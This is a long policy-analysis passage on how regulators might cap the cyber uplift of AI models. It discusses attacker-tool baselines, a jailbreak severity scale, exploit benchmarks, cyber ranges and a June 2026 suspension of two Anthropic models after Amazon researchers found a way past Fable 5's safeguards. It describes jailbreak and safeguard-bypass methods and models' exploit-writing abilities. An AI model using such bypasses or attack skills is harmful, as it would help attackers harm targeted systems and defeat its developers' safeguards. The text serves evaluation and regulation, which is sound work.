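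A baseline of freely available tools can also overstate how much those tools help an attacker. When Anthropic rates how much a jailbreak helps, it gives less credit for output that an expert has to sort through, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement. The same discount should apply to the tools in the baseline. A free scanner that flags 1,000 lines of code, five of them with real flaws, helps a novice less than a model that reports only those five.

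*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that nobody can take back open-weight models once they are released. Adding them therefore makes the list more realistic. The baseline should use these models without their safeguards because, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), people who run a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

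This list loosens the standard for closed developers whenever anyone publishes a stronger open-weight model. A company could exploit this by publishing a capable model itself to raise the baseline for its next product. A regulator could close this loophole by excluding a developer's own open-weight models from the baseline for its later products. That would be a little unfair, since attackers do have those models, but counting them would reward the company for releasing them.

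The loosest list adds every commercial model on sale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* quotes Anthropic's first description of its jailbreak scale, which included "other, weaker AI models" among an attacker's existing tools. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that more than 100 security experts and executives used a similar baseline in the June 2026 dispute over two Anthropic models, when they argued that rival models such as GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

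A baseline of this kind makes the first company to sell a dangerous capability responsible for all of the uplift, while a rival that matches it a month later is responsible for none. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

An attacker may also not be able to use the full capability of a model that is on sale, because commercial models come with classifiers and account checks. Published scores can leave out the effect of these safeguards. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers switched off the system-level safeguards of closed US models to measure their full capability, which may be far more than an ordinary customer can get out of them. If a regulator does put a rival product on the list, the comparison group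 should use it as sold, with whatever bypasses the attackers could obtain.

The best test for inclusion is probably whether attackers could still get the tool if every developer subject to the rule complied with it. Open-weight models that are already public meet this test. A domestic rival's hosted product does not, because the regulator can order the rival to restrict it, so two companies cannot each use the other's product as an excuse. A hosted model from a country beyond the regulator's reach would meet the test if its safeguards did not stop attackers. UK AISI and CAISI report that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks.

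The main objection is that a company could fail for offering what a domestic competitor already sells. But the competitor has to pass the same test, and the clause requires a new test every M months, so the unfairness should last only until the competitor's next one.

"Freely available" tools should include some that cost money. Even open-weight models cost money to run because they need computing power. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, compared with roughly $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic. The schedule already gives attackers a budget, so the list can include whatever they could afford. It should also include illegal services, an approach the Frontier Model Forum takes in a draft system for rating jailbreaks. Under the draft, help with flooding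 a website with traffic counts for little because criminals already sell that service, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*.

### Public information in California's laws

Legislators have also tried to leave out what attackers can already get. SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, excluded harm from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a "covered model" or a derivative of one. A covered model was, roughly, one that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and over $100 million to train. SB 53, which became law a year later, excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The law defines a foundation model as a model of any size that is trained on broad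 data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

The difference matters when the other source is an AI system. Suppose a new model explains how to exploit a flaw in a water company's control software, and the only other source is a small open-weight model. Under SB 1047, the small model would probably have counted as a public source because it cost too little to be a covered model, but it does not count under SB 53. If the only other source is a large rival model, neither text excludes the information.

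SB 53 therefore compares a model with a world without foundation models, as does New York's RAISE Act, which adopted California's definition. A developer cannot use this exclusion by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answer. The closest equivalent in the hypothetical example at the start is the row with an uplift of 50 points, compared with 10 points when the baseline includes the best rival model.

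The exclusion has less effect on cyber risk than that gap suggests. It applies to publicly available information that a model outputs, whereas SB 53's cyber provision covers attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. SB 1047's exclusion would have mattered more, because that bill also covered models that gave "precise instructions" for attacks on critical infrastructure.

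Both texts also let the baseline grow, perhaps unintentionally. If someone asks a model for instructions and posts the answer on a blog, the blog is arguably a source other than a model. The next developer could then claim that the information was already public. A dated list of tools avoids that argument. It also suits a limit on success rates better, since attackers often fail when using public information.

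### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published in mid-2026, is a detailed attempt to measure danger against a baseline that changes over time. It rates jailbreaks rather than whole models. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

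A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 means that it produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
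- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score.

The rater adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The rater may raise the level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a prompt that produces a common tutorial example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, is CJS-0.

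Capability gain has a special role. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows the effect. Log4Shell was a flaw that let an attacker make a server download and run a program by getting it to log specially written text. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have a high capability gain, so the rater would go on to the other axes. If the jailbreak helped find only this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, and the total might be too low. The rater can then raise the level, and Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

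A rater scoring the same jailbreak today would find zero capability gain and stop there. That score is fair for help with Log4Shell itself, but it could mislead a regulator about the model's skill. A model that could find Log4Shell in 2021 by reading unfamiliar code can probably find other flaws that no scanner detects. A present-day model might have found it the same way, or might only be reproducing it from its training data. A trial can distinguish these cases only if it uses flaws that are new to both the model and the baseline tools.

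A jailbreak can also score zero and still be harmful, because an old flaw can do damage on unpatched servers. The Frontier Model Forum includes this warning with its own draft, which resembles Anthropic's but scores each of four components from zero to three. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

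A drafter writing an uplift limit should borrow only the capability-gain axis. Adding the axes makes sense for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because one that is public and easy to use is urgent. In a legal limit, a small gain that is easy to obtain could then count the same as a large gain that is hard to obtain. The kind of trial the clause requires already reflects how easy the help is to get, since participants who can't make a bypass work will not succeed more often because of it.

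The scale measures gains from a jailbreak against tools "to which they already have access". The axis also needs to include large savings in expertise, time or resources, which Mitchell says can count as gains. Two tools that can find the same flaw are therefore not equivalent if one takes an afternoon and the other a month. Giving both groups in a trial the same number of hours captures most of this difference.

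### How quickly open-weight models catch up

How often the list needs revising depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. To measure the lag, AISI matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. It concluded in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

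The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which range from exercises for people with a technical background but little security experience to problems for specialists with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

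The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack without help. The main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best at cyber tasks, so its lag on this range was longer than the headline figure.

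AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and they have no active defenders. The real lag may be somewhat shorter than AISI measured, since the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. But two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI does not claim to know whether open-weight developers will match them as quickly.

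Moonshot AI released a newer model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed 17 steps of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. By August, a regulator who had fixed the list at the end of June would have been using a baseline six steps too low.

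The gap also varies by task. The same testers gave the models 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and asked for working exploits. The most serious result, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 on average, and Kimi K3 for none. A regulator therefore cannot estimate the baseline from a general lag of "about six months". The comparison group has to attempt each scheduled task with the strongest tools on the list.

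### Small increases that add up

Updating the baseline keeps it realistic, but it also allows small increases to add up to a large one. Suppose attackers start with a 10% success rate and five companies release models in turn, each raising the rate by 8 percentage points over the best tools then available. If each model is added to the baseline before the next is tested, all five pass a limit of ten points per model, even though together they raise the success rate to 50%.

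A limit with a moving baseline is therefore a speed limit. If it allows $X$ points and each new model joins the baseline after $L$ months, attackers' success rate can rise by up to

$$\frac{12X}{L}$$

points a year. The choice of list largely determines $L$. Suppose the list includes every commercial model and some company releases a stronger one every two months. A ten-point limit then allows up to 60 points a year. If the list stops at open-weight models and these catch up after five months, it allows up to 24. The rise cannot go on forever, because success rates stop at 100%. But once the baseline passes 90%, no system can add more than ten points and the limit has no effect. The regulator then has to replace the task with a harder one.

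One remedy is to freeze the baseline at a fixed date. If the regulator froze it at the original 10%, the first of the five models would pass at 18% and the second would fail at 26%. The objection is that the regulator would eventually reject models that help attackers no more than free tools do. Suppose free tools now give attackers a 35% success rate, and a new hosted model gives them 35% too. The model would fail because its uplift over the frozen baseline is 25 points, even though it adds nothing to what attackers can already do. Its users, including defenders, might then switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

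The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a capability that looks advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. A frozen baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021, makes more sense when crossing the threshold only triggers safeguards, because an unnecessary safeguard does less harm than an unnecessary ban.

Another remedy is a dated review, in which the list stays fixed for a set period and a public body then decides what to add and publishes its reasons. The success rate can still rise, but someone has to look at the running total and defend the next increase. The period should be short, because with a lag of four to seven months, a list fixed for a year would probably be out of date for about half that time.

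A cumulative cap adds a second limit on the total rise since a fixed date. Suppose a system may add no more than 10 points to the current baseline and no more than 25 to the original one. The first three of the five models would pass, since the third brings the total rise to 24 points. The fourth would fail because it would bring the total to 32. Companies that release later would not be at a disadvantage, because any number of them could release models at the permitted level.

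The cap has the same weakness as a frozen baseline if free tools alone can reach it. Developers outside the regulator's jurisdiction could publish models that push the total past 25 points, and every regulated system of ordinary ability would then fail. An exception for systems that add almost nothing to the current free tools would fix this. The exception has to allow a small effect because no trial can prove that an effect is exactly zero. This allowance, E in the clause below, should be much smaller than X, since a large one would restart the drift.

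A drafter could combine the review and the cap in two additions to the clause:

> The regulator shall list as baseline tools those that the attackers in the schedule could obtain and afford even if every developer subject to this rule complied with it. The regulator shall revise the list every six months. A system shall not raise the success rate at any scheduled attack task more than C percentage points above the rate that similar attackers reached with the first list, unless the developer shows that the system adds no more than E percentage points to the rate they reach with the current list.

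The regulator would also need to keep the original tasks and copies of the original tools. Otherwise, once it replaces an easy task with a harder one, nobody could measure how much attackers' success rate has risen since the first list.

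## The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models because of their cyber capabilities. The government had no published limit on uplift, no list of baseline tools and no agreed test. An executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation between developers and the government. The controls lasted eighteen days, and for much of that time the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether anything was wrong, a disagreement that an uplift clause would have settled in part.

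### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both products use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work.

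Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June, as Herrera and Nolan recount in *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. The company was still arguing its case when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., imposing the controls. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

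Talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, which he could change at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because the government knew who would use it. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

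### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

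The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person never leaves the country. For example, Anthropic would need a licence to let Fable 5 answer a question from a Canadian engineer working for an American software company in Ohio. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore had to block all users to exclude foreign nationals, who included some of its own employees.

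Lutnick based the order on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this use of the law novel. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised since 2009 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's drafters thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

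Neither ground required the department to decide how much a model may help attackers or what baseline to measure that help against, as an uplift limit would.

### Two accounts of one demonstration

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set (*How Amazon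 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

The administration was already worried about Mythos. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* reports that Senator Mark Warner described an authorised test of the model at a hearing on 11 June. He said that, according to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could get in that fast, according to Cumhuriyet's *İddia*. Tom's Hardware relays a report that officials suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting that the NSA was pushing for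 emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have prompted the order without being the only reason for it.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. At the end of June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

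Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, had a lot of money at stake, and did not say how often each model succeeded. It had some outside support from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings.

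The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* relays a senior White House official's claim that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to work with the government. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the 90-minute deadline came with no details of the threat. Both accounts could be broadly true if Anthropic saw no reason to recall its product over a finding it considered minor, and officials who considered the finding grave took that as a refusal.

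Government testers did not resolve the question. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Administration officials told WIRED that the NSA had confirmed the bypass and that they would not debate how serious it was, according to The Geek's *Власти США требуют от Anthropic закрыть все способы обхода ограничений Fable 5*, a Russian summary of WIRED's article. Both findings can be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap, but neither measures how much an attacker would gain by using it.

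### What it took to lift the controls

The same officials said that Fable 5 could return only once Anthropic had dealt with the ways around its safeguards. Security experts said that ruling out all jailbreaks was impossible. Lutnick eventually accepted looser terms. According to his letter, as reported by DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them. It had also committed to working with the government on protocols, standards and releases.

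The commitments Anthropic listed include giving government testers early access to models and their safeguards, reporting significant jailbreaks quickly, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with other companies. These are promises about how the company will manage risk, and none sets a result that Fable 5 must achieve. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

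The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic claims that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Without one, nobody outside the company can judge whether the added protection justifies the extra false alarms, and a regulator could not apply a cap on refusals of benign requests.

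When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout the suspension. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If that is true, the classifier does little to hinder attackers unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop them. If it isn't, Anthropic overstated how ordinary the help was.

### Applying the drafted clause

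The baseline is the part of the uplift clause that would have done most to settle the argument over Amazon's report. The list of baseline tools would exclude GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, because the regulator could restrict them too, but it would include Kimi K2.7 if that model's safeguards did not stop attackers. Anthropic's defence would then depend on Kimi K2.7 alone. Testers could check that defence by giving Kimi K2.7 the same code and number of attempts as Fable 5. If the two models did equally well, Amazon's examples would not be evidence of uplift. But Anthropic's claim that Kimi "could" find the flaws would be true but misleading if Kimi found them once in fifty attempts and Fable 5 found them every time.

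The clause also specifies what to test. In this dispute, officials feared the full abilities of Mythos, while Anthropic defended what Fable 5 had actually done. Under the clause, testers would have examined Fable 5 as released, together with Amazon's technique. Mythos 5 would have needed a separate test of whether impostors could get through its vetting, and Amazon's report would have been no reason to suspend it.

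This doesn't address the fear that worse bypasses will follow. If friendly researchers needed only two days to find a small gap, an official could reasonably expect hostile ones to find a larger gap later. That risk is the reason for the supporting test of the bare model.

The task list would have narrowed the dispute but not ended it. It would have excluded most of Amazon's examples, which are low-risk under Anthropic's own categories, and left the one exploit. In a trial, that exploit would count only if it helped a participant complete an attack on the list.

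Agreeing on the amount, X, would have helped little that week, because Amazon supplied examples rather than the success rates needed to calculate a difference. But the clause puts the burden of proof on the developer before release. Anthropic says that its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. That work shows how hard the safeguards are to beat, but not how many more attackers would succeed with Fable 5 than with the baseline tools. Under the clause, Anthropic could not have relied on its own judgement to release Fable 5 on 9 June without a trial that measured this difference. The clause would also have prevented the government from recalling the model on the basis of a few examples.

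The definition of the attacker would have left the most unresolved. The clause protects against moderately skilled people, but one of Lutnick's legal grounds was about foreign military intelligence. That threat falls under the separate clause for states, which would still have left much to expert judgement.

### Acting before a standard exists

Critics objected to how the government made the decision as well as to the result. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (CyberScoop, *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them against the same standard, and what would persuade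 it to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A published clause would have answered many of these questions in advance.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such letters, unlike licences, do not need review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also doubted that more regulation would mean more national security.

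The government's better argument is that it could not wait. Writing a standard takes months, and officials believed that foreign attackers might gain Mythos's abilities within days. A hosted model can go offline and come back, so a mistaken suspension is easier to undo than a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. The suspension also hurt defenders by taking a tool away from them. But if officials had good evidence of a serious bypass, a short suspension was defensible even without a standard.

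Urgency does not explain why the company received no written account of the problem. A single paragraph could have stated the task, the bypass and the tools that officials were comparing it with. Nor does urgency justify controls with no end date. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could later publish a control stating which technical parameters concern it, so that every developer would know. An uplift rule could include an emergency power from the start:

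> The regulator may suspend a system without a completed trial if it has evidence that the system probably exceeds the limit. It shall tell the developer in writing which attack task, bypass and baseline tools the evidence concerns. The suspension shall end after D days unless the regulator shows that attackers cannot achieve similar results with the baseline tools.

D can be small, because comparing models on a few known flaws is much quicker than running a trial with hundreds of people. Anthropic says it had made such a comparison by the evening of 12 June. The burden of proof moves to the regulator here because the developer will already have met it before release.

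## Measuring uplift in trials, benchmarks and simulated networks

A trial with people can measure both success rates in the uplift clause, one with the AI system and one with only the baseline tools. Benchmarks and simulated networks usually test an AI system working alone, which is cheaper and quicker but doesn't measure uplift directly.

### Trials with people

An uplift trial works much like a drug trial. The organisers recruit people who fit the rule's description of an attacker, randomly assign them to work with or without the AI system, and compare the two groups' success rates. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might also be more skilled, which would inflate the measured uplift.

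The main cyber trial so far is one RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. It had 157 participants, some novices and some with a technical background. Half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Both groups attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a whole attack.

AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices' gains were largest on the first questions of a chain, which RAND interprets as AI giving them basic skills and the motivation to continue. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. RAND describes its estimates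 as generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

That does not mean AI made no difference, because a small trial can easily miss real uplift. Suppose the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are equal. Each group then needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

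people, where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 82 people per group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090. If each of them worked for eight hours, the second trial would use more than 17,000 hours of participants' time.

RAND had about 78 people per group, slightly too few to reliably detect even the jump from 20% to 40%. Detecting uplift within a skill level is harder still. If half of each group were novices, the trial could reliably detect a rise from 20% among novices only if it reached about 50%, and it would usually miss an uplift of 18 points.

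Such a result would count differently under the uplift clause than in a scientific journal, because the developer has to prove that uplift is below the limit. With 39 novices per group and success rates of 20% and 38%, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that uplift was below about 35 points. A ten-point limit would therefore keep the system off the market, even though the trial found no significant effect.

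RAND's comparison group had no AI, so the trial used the strictest possible baseline. The trial tested the models with at least some of their safeguards working. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times. A trial under the clause would also have to give participants the safeguard bypasses that attackers could obtain, since participants may not know where to find them.

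The trial's biggest weakness is its age. The participants used chatbots, which give advice that a person must carry out. Sperisen and colleagues later used Claude Code, which runs commands itself, to solve all the same challenges for less than $20 in total. It needed only simple prompts and occasional help when a process got stuck.

No trial of adequate size with agents of this kind appears to have been published by December 2026. Two other comparisons from that year involve agents, but neither assigned people at random. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one newcomer who used an open-source hacking agent for almost a year, and compared the results with those of 29 people who had entered the same competition a year earlier. With only one participant, nobody can separate the effect of the agent from that of a year of practice. Help Net Security's *What happens when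 AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 teams without them, but the teams with agents may also have been unusually good at hacking.

If an agent can complete an attack alone, a trial only needs to test whether a moderately skilled person can install it, get past its safeguards and restart it when it stalls. Sperisen and colleagues note that some non-technical users may still find installing Claude Code daunting, although a chatbot can help them. Such a trial could take an afternoon per person, but it would need as many participants as other uplift trials.

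### Benchmarks for writing exploits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. Testers can run it overnight on a new model and compare the score with those of older models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks that academic researchers built with help from industry. Cheng, Lucas and their colleagues work for Anthropic, whose model scored highest on both.

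ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that later fixed it, and must write an exploit. The scoring covers 16 capabilities in five tiers, from triggering the flaw to running any program inside the V8 process.

A program does the scoring, so two examiners should get the same result. For the lower tiers, it runs the exploit on the vulnerable and patched copies and checks whether the two behave differently. For the higher tiers, the exploit must answer challenges built into V8, and the program changes the memory layout between attempts so that a model can't pass by reusing an address that happened to work once.

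ExploitGym tests AI models on 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and open-source projects. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to run its own code on a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A second AI model checks whether the attack used the intended flaw.

That check lowers the scores considerably. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of the Mythos 5 model that the US government restricted in June 2026, retrieved the text in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 36 and 15. A researcher studying one skill has good reason to prefer the lower number, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so an uplift test should count both numbers.

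Old flaws create another problem, because a model may have read about them during training. SCONE-bench, by Cheng and colleagues, tests attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. To avoid the problem, they used 12 attacks reported after the models' training data ended, and scored each model by how much money it could steal in simulation. Mythos Preview reached $35 million, $15 million more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit every contract. A score in dollars can therefore depend heavily on one or two high-value contracts.

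Benchmarks of this kind measure a single stage of an attack. ExploitBench tells the model where the flaw is, although finding it may be the hardest part of a real attack, and does not require the model to reach a victim's browser or stay hidden afterwards. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, uses a broader set of tasks, including a suite in which models must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 63% and 39%, and neither model solved any at the top level, Elite. The older model's scores suggest that human difficulty labels can be a poor guide to what a model will find difficult, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a model that fails easy tasks will also fail hard ones.

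### Which stages AI makes cheaper

Google DeepMind has a method for deciding which stages of a cyberattack are worth testing. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued, and chose seven typical attack chains from them. They compare these chains to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation, because the same attacks can be reassessed whenever a new model appears.

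For each attack chain, the analysts assess how much time, effort and knowledge each stage takes a human attacker, and how hard it is to repeat at scale. They look for bottlenecks, stages where attackers struggle to advance and defenders have a good chance of stopping them. They then test whether AI reduces the time, effort or knowledge those stages require.

For example, suppose an attack takes 100 hours: 5 to study the target, 60 to develop an exploit and 35 for everything else. A model that does 90% of the work of studying the target reduces the total to 95.5 hours, while one that does 90% of the work on the exploit reduces it to 46. Someone with 50 hours available could finish the attack only with the second model. A benchmark score of 90% therefore represents much more uplift for exploit development than for studying the target.

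The method depends on experts' estimates of those costs and on attacks that Google noticed, so it probably misses some of the best-hidden ones. But it gives a regulator a reasoned way to choose the short list of attack tasks that the clause requires.

Rodriguez and colleagues turned the analysis into 50 new challenges. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them, but none of the 12 hard ones, and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts. That result has little bearing on the models of late 2026, but their criticism of other tests is still relevant. They found that evaluators focused on AI's ability to exploit flaws and neglected how it could help attackers avoid detection and keep their access. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out a year later, also focus on exploitation.

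### AISI's simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can link the stages of an attack. Testers place an agent on a machine connected to a simulated network, give it a goal and let it work until it succeeds or uses up its budget. They usually set the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

AISI's early ranges each contained a planted route to the goal. AISI compared open-weight and closed models on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network. Cooling Tower is an attack on an industrial control system. In May 2026 CyberScoop reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

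Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's success rate. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 7% to 65%. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, but this doesn't establish that Mythos Preview was better at the task. In ten attempts each, two equally capable models with a success rate near 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

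AISI did not plant an attack route in Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. It built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate sections for corporate systems, management and research. The agent starts without a login and has to obtain the password hash of the research section's main administrator. This scrambled form of the password can give control of the section's Windows machines.

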